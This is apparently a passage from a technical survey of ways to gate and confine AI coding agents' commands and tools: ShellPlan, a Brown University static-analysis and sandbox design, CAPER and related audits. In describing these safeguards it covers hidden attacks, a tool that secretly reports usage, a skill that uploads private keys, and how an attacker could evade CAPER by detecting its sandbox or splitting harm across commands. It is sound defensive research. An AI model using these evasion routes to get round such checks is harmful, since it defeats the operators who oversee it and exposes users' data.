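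Each step in a plan has three parts, written ⟨A, w₀ w₁ … wₙ, R⟩. A holds any temporary variable settings, w₀ is the program's name, w₁ … wₙ are its arguments, and R lists redirections, which connect the program's input or output to files. The name must appear literally in the text, so a script cannot compute which program to start. The arguments may contain variables, file patterns and the output of smaller plans. Steps are joined by operators such as `;`, `&&` and the pipe `|`, which feeds one program's output into the next.

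Suppose that an agent wants to look at the data before it writes the report:

```sh
sort "$SOURCE" | head -n 5
```

ShellPlan turns this into two steps joined by a pipe. It first checks that the policy permits `sort` and `head`, that neither is an interpreter, and that their options and redirections are acceptable. It cannot check the value of `SOURCE` until it carries out the plan, when it expands the variable and checks the arguments again. If the value is `data.csv`, the command goes ahead. If it is a forbidden option, ShellPlan stops before starting `sort`. ShellPlan starts each approved program through execve, the operating system's function for running a program with a fixed list of arguments, so no shell reinterprets the text.

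The options need checking because tools that people use only to look at files can often do other things. `sort`, for example, has an option that writes its output to a file. An early version of ShellPlan had no specifications for such tools. It permitted 32 of 55 test commands in which ordinary inspection tools wrote files or started other programs, even though it parsed the commands correctly.

The finished version has specifications for 20 utilities, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `sort`, `find` and six read-only subcommands of the version-control program `git`. Each specification lists the permitted options and number of arguments, and ShellPlan escalates everything else. An oversight therefore causes a false alarm rather than a missed effect, as with the restricted Python interpreters.

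Two of the utilities, `sed` and `git`, need extra care because they can start other programs. `sed` edits text using small scripts that can contain shell commands, so ShellPlan runs it in a mode that rejects such scripts. `git` reads settings from the project, and some of these name programs for it to start, so the effects of `git status` depend on files not named in the command. ShellPlan reads these settings before running `git` and continues only if every one is on an approved list.

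If the policy permits writing in W, the project's folder, ShellPlan also controls redirections such as `> out/sorted.csv`. It checks the path before approval and again when it opens the file, and refuses a path that leads outside W. This catches symbolic links out of W, which can't be detected from the command's text alone. The checks cover only files that ShellPlan opens itself, so they don't apply when report.py opens out/summary.csv from within Python.

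### The two theorems and their assumptions

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. Theorem 6.1, on single interpretation, has two parts:

- If ShellPlan escalates a command or the policy rejects its plan, ShellPlan starts none of the plan's steps and opens none of its redirection targets. It may run only a fixed set of read-only probes, such as one that lists git's settings.
- If the policy approves the plan, every process that ShellPlan itself starts is either a probe or a step of the plan that has passed the checks after expansion. No part of the original text goes to a shell.

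The proof is by induction on the height of the plan. A plan inside another plan always has a smaller height, and ShellPlan applies the same checks to every step at every level of nesting.

This theorem limits which programs ShellPlan starts, but not what they do afterwards. Theorem 6.2, on effect containment, covers that under two assumptions:

- **A1, the trusted base.** The environment variables that ShellPlan inherits, the configuration files outside W and the programs outside W are trustworthy. An attacker controls only the text that the agent reads and the files inside W.
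- **A2, the behaviour of specified utilities.** A utility that starts with permitted arguments and settings writes no files, apart from the temporary files of `sort` and an index that `git` refreshes. It starts other programs only if trusted configuration tells it to. It also interprets its options in the same way as its specification does. The probes write no files and start no programs.

Suppose A1 and A2 hold, the policy approves a plan, and every step uses a specified utility. Then every resulting process is a step of the plan, a probe, or a helper that trusted configuration calls for. Apart from what these helpers write, the only files written are approved redirection targets and the two exceptions in A2.

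Theorem 6.2 has the same form as the chain E(p) ⊆ Ê(p) ⊆ D. The plan and the specifications determine the computed set, which ShellPlan compares with the policy. But the left-hand inclusion depends on assumption A2, which an analyser would otherwise have to prove from the code of utilities such as `sort` or `grep`. The arguments are also still interpreted a second time, because each utility parses its own.

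Li therefore tested parts of A2. For all 1,213 tested options of the specified utilities, the specification matched the program's behavior on whether the option takes the next word as its value. An earlier round had found nine mismatches. `git` started no unexpected program in 765 traced runs with permitted settings. These tests are good evidence for the versions that Li used, but an update to a utility could invalidate A2 without any change to ShellPlan.

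The theorems also apply only to a model, not to the program that implements it. Two rounds of line-by-line review and automated testing found 14 security flaws in earlier versions of the code. In the third round, none of the 21 active attacks succeeded where the theorem applies, but the review found that in one case the code still fails to recognise a folder of git metadata that it should protect.

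### What the theorems exclude

Under its read-only policy, ShellPlan would escalate all three lines from the start of this section because it does not support `cd`, has no specification for `rm`, and treats `python3` as an interpreter. Interpreters such as `python` and `sh`, and tools such as `xargs` that start other programs, can have any effect, depending on the code or names they receive. ShellPlan escalates these programs instead of assigning them ⊤.

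A developer can permit more programs, but permitting a program does not extend Theorem 6.2 to it. `npm`, which manages JavaScript packages, runs code from the project, so ShellPlan filters its subcommands but does not guarantee a bound on their effects. The same applies to `make`, which runs the commands in a project's build file, to the test program `pytest`, and to every other utility without a specification. ShellPlan marks steps that use these programs as outside the specifications, and the theorem does not apply to any plan that contains such a step.

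Li also leaves the secrecy of files out of scope, so an approved `cat` may read a file outside W. If D permits reading only data.csv, neither theorem proves that a plan reads no other file.

### What the restrictions cost

ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 harmful commands in Li's six test sets. In a separate set of ordinary commands, it escalated 12 of the 161 that only read files (7.45%) and approved none of the 316 that did more than read.

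A further experiment measured the effect on agents' work. Ten models attempted 10 harmless tasks and 9 tasks with hidden attacks, with no one available to approve escalated commands. Six of the harmless tasks were ordinary development work. The prompts for the other four were deliberately written to request shell features that ShellPlan does not support.

| Harmless tasks completed | No gate | ShellPlan |
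|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, six frontier models | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Ordinary work, four smaller models | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Unsupported features, six frontier models | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Unsupported features, four smaller models | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| All | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

None of the 90 attacks succeeded with ShellPlan, compared with 62 without a gate. ShellPlan also prevented agents from completing 19 harmless tasks, 15 of which were designed to cause escalations. Stronger models coped well because they could usually find another way to write the command. A gate that used a language model to check each command let 6 attacks through and allowed the agents to complete 87 tasks. It took about six seconds per task, compared with about a thousandth of a second for ShellPlan.

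Li's own tasks may suit ShellPlan, so the test on recorded work by real agents is more informative. Li fixed the test's predictions in advance and replayed 60 sessions. In the 48 sessions where agents were repairing bugs from SWE-bench Verified, ShellPlan approved 343 of the 456 steps that only read files, or 75.2%. In the other 12, from the agent framework OpenHands, it approved none of the 108 such steps. Every command in those sessions began with a `cd` to the project's folder.

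Most of the 221 escalations look avoidable, since `cd` and `nl`, a program that numbers lines, caused 198 of them. Supporting `nl` requires only another specification. To support `cd`, the compiler would have to track the current folder, as any analyser of the three-line example must.

ShellPlan approved only 28.5% of 1,523 commands from another collection, which pairs shell commands with English descriptions. One approved command printed a different result from Bash, although Li had predicted no mismatches. The mismatch didn't cause any file writes or start any extra programs, but an agent could draw a wrong conclusion from such output.

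Commands that change files are a bigger problem. Even when the policy permitted writing in the project's folder, ShellPlan approved only 2 of 20 test commands that changed ordinary files there, or 4 under a broader policy. When Li added `pytest` to the permitted programs for the SWE-bench sessions, 44 of 398 approved commands, all of them runs of `pytest`, had effects that the policy prohibited, beyond the exceptions in A2. Coding agents run tests often, and no specification of `pytest` can bound what a project's own tests do.

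## Tool code that is analysed beforehand and confined while it runs

Runtime restrictions can limit a program's effects even when no specification can, as with `pytest`. In April 2026, Adam and colleagues at Brown University presented a design that combines such restrictions with static analysis. It applies to tools, which are programs an agent's model can call by name, for example to write a file or run a git command. Tools usually come from a tool server, which another developer may have written and may also run. The agent's own program, the client, gives the model a plain-English description of each tool and passes on the model's requests.

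Nothing guarantees that these descriptions are accurate. The Brown group's main example is a tool whose description says only that it writes some content to a file. In Python, it would look roughly like this:

```python
def write_file(path, content):
    metrics.send({"tool": "write_file", "bytes": len(content)})
    with open(path, "w") as target:
        target.write(content)
```

The description omits the `metrics` line, which reports each use of the tool and the size of the text to an outside server. This reporting may be acceptable for an open-source project but not for a company's confidential code.

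### A path that arrives at run time

An analyser can find both effects, a file write and a network write. But if D permits writing only in `~/workspace`, the analyser cannot prove that the tool stays there, because the model supplies `path` with each call. This is true even though the tool contains no `eval` and looks nothing up by a computed name.

Let E(p, x) be the set of effects that program p has on input x, and let E(p) be the union of these sets over all inputs. For this tool, E(p) contains a write to every path on the machine. The analyser is right to reject the tool, because some call could overwrite ~/.bashrc, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts. A more precise analyser would reject it too. Adam and colleagues still count such rejections as false positives, because they judge single calls rather than the whole tool. If the model requests a file in ~/workspace and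 D also permits the network write, then E(p, x) ⊆ D for that call, even though E(p) ⊆ D is false.

The path is known by the time the tool opens the file, so a check at that moment can determine whether the path is allowed. ShellPlan does this by rechecking a command's arguments after expanding the variables. The library behind TACIT, the server that runs agents' Scala code, also checks paths while the program runs.

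### From a tool's source code to a permitted call

The Brown design has four steps.

First, an analyser produces a synopsis, a coarse list of the tool's effects and the inputs that influence them. It looks for calls to library functions annotated with their effects. It does not rely on system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, because the system call `write` can send data to a file, a network connection or another program. If a tool makes a system call outside the annotated functions, the analyser should reject the tool or report a very broad effect. For `write_file`, the synopsis has three entries: `path` influences a file write, `content` influences a file write, and `content` influences a network write. The last entry is an over-approximation, because only the length of the text leaves the machine.

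Next, the developer wraps the effects whose scope depends on the call, using small sandboxes from a trusted library:

```python
def write_file(path, content, settings):
    metrics.send({"tool": "write_file", "bytes": len(content)})
    sandbox.write(path, content, settings)
```

`sandbox.write` compares the path with the settings just before writing, and fails if they don't permit it.

A second analysis then checks the developer's work. It treats wrapped and plain writes as different kinds of effect, so it can list every effect that still has no wrapper. It also rejects the tool if any instruction might alter `settings` before they reach the sandbox. These checks would catch a developer who forgot a wrapper or replaced the client's settings with more permissive ones.

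Finally, the client receives the synopsis when it connects to the server. For each call, it compares the synopsis with the policy for the current situation, then either refuses the call or sends it with settings that apply only to that call.

The example policy permits network writes unless the session involves sensitive data, permits file writes in ~/workspace if the user has asked for a file edit, and forbids everything else. On an ordinary project, the client permits the wrapped tool and limits its file writes to ~/workspace. On a confidential project, it refuses the call because the `metrics` line is still an unwrapped network write. It refuses the original tool on both projects because nothing confines that tool's file writes.

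These steps lead to a chain of inclusions like the one for scripts. Let U be the set of effects that the synopsis lists as unwrapped, and C the set of effects that the settings permit. Then for every input x,

E(p, x) ⊆ U ∪ C ⊆ D.

The two analyses and the sandbox library establish the left-hand inclusion. The client establishes the right-hand one by checking that U ⊆ D and choosing settings for which C ⊆ D. Neither step requires knowing the path in advance.

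Some tools start other programs, whose code the analyser does not cover. The Brown prototype runs these programs under `try`, a command that places a temporary writable layer over the real file system. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the command in detail. The program can read its own changes as usual, but the real files stay unchanged until someone accepts the changes. The prototype compares the changes with the policy when the program ends. It also sends the program's network traffic through a local filter that allows only certain domains.

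### What the wrappers depend on

The small sandboxes are ordinary functions inside the tool's own program. Only the second analysis ensures that the tool doesn't bypass them by calling `open`, so that analysis has to be sound. Reflection is again a problem, because in Python a reachable `exec` could write a file without a wrapper or replace `sandbox.write` with a function that ignores its settings. A sound analyser would have to return ⊤ for such a tool, even if the developer had carefully wrapped everything else.

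The prototype analyses only Rust, a compiled language with strict types and no `eval`. It is built on Paralegal, a Rust analyser. *Soundness of the Graphs*, a note on Paralegal's design, limits the guarantee to effects that appear in "safe" Rust (the part in which the compiler checks every use of memory) or in the types of functions. The note leaves a formal proof to future work. It also gives an example of a missed dependency, in which a program changes a value inside a `RefCell` container through a reference that normally permits only reading. If a developer kept the sandbox settings in such a container, the second analysis might miss a change to them. The design is meant to protect against negligent or confused developers, who are unlikely to do this by accident.

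The client also needs evidence that the server is running the analysed code. Adam and colleagues would get this evidence through remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program a machine is running. They list attestation among the things a complete system still needs.

Many tool servers are written in Python or JavaScript. The Brown group says that similar techniques can work there but that soundness is "significantly harder" to achieve, so the analysis would probably reject more valid calls. The evidence in earlier sections supports this. Even in Rust, the analysis covers only the Rust code and reveals little about shell commands, databases or web services. The network filter can only allow or block whole domains, so it cannot, for example, let an agent read posts on a social network but stop it from publishing one.

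### Three scenarios under four mechanisms

The researchers tested the prototype on an open-source tool server for programmers. Each of their three scenarios has an intended variant, in which the agent does what the user wants, and a divergent one with an unwanted effect:

- In the key-file scenario, the user asks the agent to save an API key (a password for an online service) in the project's folder and add instructions to .bashrc. In the divergent variant, the model guesses the wrong folder for the key.
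- In the shared-server scenario, the user works on an open-source library and a confidential application with the same tools. In the divergent variant, the server secretly reports their use, as `write_file` does.
- In the publishing scenario, the agent copies a settings file into a project and later pushes the project to GitHub. In the divergent variant, the settings file contains a secret key.

They recorded sessions with two small Claude models and replayed the same sessions under each mechanism, so that chance differences in the models' behaviour could not affect the comparison. The global sandbox, which Anthropic provides, applied one fixed policy to the whole server.

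| Scenario and variant | No protection | Global sandbox | Static analysis alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key file, intended | allowed | blocked (wrong) | blocked (wrong) | allowed |
| Key file, divergent | allowed (wrong) | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Shared server, intended | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Shared server, divergent | allowed (wrong) | allowed (wrong) | blocked | blocked |
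| Publishing, intended | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Publishing, divergent | allowed (wrong) | allowed (wrong) | blocked | blocked |
| Correct | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Static analysis alone stopped all three divergent variants. Its one mistake was blocking the intended variant in the key-file scenario. Because static analysis cannot always determine run-time values, it could not show that the writes would go only to permitted paths, so the client refused them all. If the policy in the other two scenarios had confined writes to one folder, the client would probably have refused their intended variants too.

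The global sandbox made the same mistake for a different reason. Its fixed policy forbids changes to files like .bashrc. It let the secret reports and the secret key through because it had no rule against network access.

One advantage of combining static analysis with confinement is greater than the table suggests. With static analysis alone, the client refused every shell command once the settings file contained a key. If the client also confines commands while they run, it can hide that one file from git and still publish the rest of the project.

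This was a small qualitative test on Rust code, with six cases and one tool server. It did not measure how many ordinary calls the system would refuse. The comparison also favours the combination, because the prototype assumes that an "oracle" supplies the right policy before each call, whereas the global sandbox had to use one policy throughout. Some of the difference is therefore due to better policies, not to analysis. In practice a user or a language model would have to write those policies, and the wrappers would not stop an effect that a policy wrongly permits.

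### CAPER, which judges a command by what it did

Another approach is to run the command first and then decide whether to keep the results. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) does this with CAPER, a system for coding agents. It gives the example of `make clean && make`, which should delete old build products and recompile a project. In one folder it does that, but in another the project's build file makes the same command delete the source code and its history. A checker that reads only the command must treat the two cases alike.

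CAPER handles each shell command in five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there without outside network access, records the system calls, and holds back the output.
3. It reduces the record to a short report, which lists changed files with the differences in their text, attempted connections, reads of credentials, and printed output. For output and attempted transfers, it also lists files that the same process had read beforehand.
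4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Let O be the set of effects that CAPER observes during a run. Then O ⊆ E(p), because one run may not show everything the program can do. A proof about every run would need the opposite inclusion, E(p) ⊆ O. CAPER can still use O because it keeps the results of the run it observed rather than executing the command again.

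Reflection therefore does not prevent CAPER from observing what a script does. A sound analyser must reject the report script that hides `eval` under the name `number`, whatever data.csv contains. With ordinary data, CAPER would observe one read and one write, and the model could allow them. If a later data file contained code that deleted something, the deletion would appear in CAPER's report for that run.

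### CAPER's results

Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six existing systems on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, contains 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. The researchers built the second, YoloFS-Ext, which has 102 tasks in which a tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each of these tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always a false alarm.

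Four of the six systems, CARE and three safety models, judge the text of commands or conversations. CARE scores the risk of shell commands. The fifth system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of each command's changes and leaves the agent to undo them. The sixth is Auto Mode, the permission system in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

| System | SABER: tasks with harm | YoloFS-Ext: tasks with harm | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
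|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
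| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers had corrected errors in SABER's scoring program. With the original program, CAPER's harm rate was 9.0% and the lowest among the six other systems was 16.0%, so the correction does not explain CAPER's lead.

A further experiment compared observed effects with predicted ones. When the approving model in CAPER was given the whole conversation but no report, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks in YoloFS-Ext ended in harm. When the same model first predicted the effects from the command and the files it refers to, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than the 7.8% with observed effects. But with predictions the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% with observed effects. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, because the model could not read the compiled code. The predictions came from a language model and carry no guarantee,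 but the trade-off resembles that of a sound analyser, which must also reject any script it can't prove safe.

With CAPER, agents completed 48.6% of SABER tasks without harm, compared with 57.4% when nobody checked their commands. They also declined tasks or stopped to ask the user more often. The approver blocked nearly a quarter of all commands in the benchmark. A decision typically took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second for each allowed command.

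### What one run leaves out

A script that deletes a log file only on Fridays will pass on a Tuesday. This is harmless as long as the agent runs it only through CAPER, which would detect the deletion on Friday. But the agent may leave the script in the project, where the user or an automatic job later runs it without CAPER. The approver is instructed to look for changes that take effect later, such as a command that runs at every start-up, but this helps only if the danger is recognisable from the changed files.

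An attacker could write a tool that does no harm when it detects the sandbox, or spread the harm over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark contains such an attacker. In YoloFS-Ext the hidden tool changes a file every time it runs, which is close to ideal for a system that watches files. The low rates of harm are good evidence about careless agents and simple traps, but weaker evidence about an attacker who knows how CAPER works.

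Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an email or delete data from someone else's server, so CAPER blocks outside connections and reports the attempts. But many tasks need the network, and the researchers suggest a proxy that records requests and returns placeholder answers. The command's later effects might then differ from those it would have with real answers. An approved upload would still have to be sent, presumably in a second run that nobody has observed. Downloads from approved sources are easier to handle because the downloaded data arrives inside the container, where CAPER can remove it.

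The final decision also depends on a language model, which may misread the report. An operator who already has a set D could instead test directly whether O ⊆ D for files and connections. This would make the decision predictable, but the test could not take the user's request into account as the model can.

### Whether a sandbox makes the analysis unnecessary

An operating-system sandbox enforces its limits whatever the code contains. A program can open a file or a connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, whether the request comes from an ordinary function, an `exec`, a compiled library or another program that the script has started. If S is the set of effects that the sandbox permits, the effects of any confined script lie in S, even if an analyser returns ⊤ for that script. The operator can rely on this limit without understanding the script, provided that the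 kernel and the sandbox work correctly.

Suppose a sandbox lets the disguised `eval` script read data.csv and Python's own files, write out/summary.csv, and do nothing else. Code hidden in data.csv could put false figures in the summary, but it could not delete data.csv or send it anywhere. If an operator can choose S in this way, so that S ⊆ D, containment needs no prior analysis. For Python scripts this is a strong argument. The wrappers in the Brown design are weaker in this respect because they depend on a sound analyser.

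However, many systems cannot express D so exactly. A sandbox that lets git connect to GitHub permits the push with the secret key as well as the one without it, because both use the same kinds of system call. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which programs cannot bypass a sandbox, but its rules do not depend on why an action occurs, while checks on an agent's intentions cover the reason but can be bypassed. Its design first determines what a tool should be allowed to do in the current context, then has the kernel enforce that list before the tool starts.

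This supports choosing S separately for each call, but doesn't in itself justify analysing code. Static analysis doesn't detect whether a settings file contains a key either. In the Brown test, that information came from the policy.

Zhao and colleagues object that a sandbox can also stop a program halfway. `try` and CAPER largely avoid this for files, since they can discard all of a command's changes together. But Lamprou and colleagues do not claim that `try` protects against programs that deliberately try to escape it, and neither system can take back a message already sent from the machine. The Brown system still has the problem across several calls. If the client refuses the fourth call in a sequence, the effects of the first three remain. Adam and colleagues leave all-or-nothing sequences to future work.

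Analysis lets an operator learn about a tool's effects before running it. It can reveal the hidden `metrics` line before any report goes out, so the operator can decline to install the tool. It can also show that a tool needs neither a sandbox nor anyone's approval. The Brown group's example is a planning tool on the same server that has no outside effects, so the client can permit it under any policy. For tools that do have effects, the synopsis helps the operator choose S, and the researchers suggest giving it to a language model that writes the policies. Without the synopsis, an operator may discover that a limit was too tight only when the tool fails partway through its work.

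A trial run in a closed environment can provide some of the same knowledge. *AgentSpy* (2026) distinguishes a sandbox, which protects the user while the agent runs, from an audit, which helps the operator decide whether to use a skill in production. *AgentSpy* records an agent's system calls and checks them against rules. In one example, an altered skill makes the agent run a script that uploads the user's private login keys and then performs the expected validation, so the result alone would not raise suspicion.

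Trial runs depend on getting the tools to run and on choosing inputs that expose what they do. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, tried to audit 100 repositories of tool servers this way and completed a basic scan of 35. They then reran 33 of the 35 and saw text from files, settings or inputs reach the model in 12. They point out that seeing no such flow does not prove that none exists. For safety, their system skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they delete, write, install or run something. A static analyser can examine those tools without running them, and its result covers every input if it can resolve the constructs in their code.
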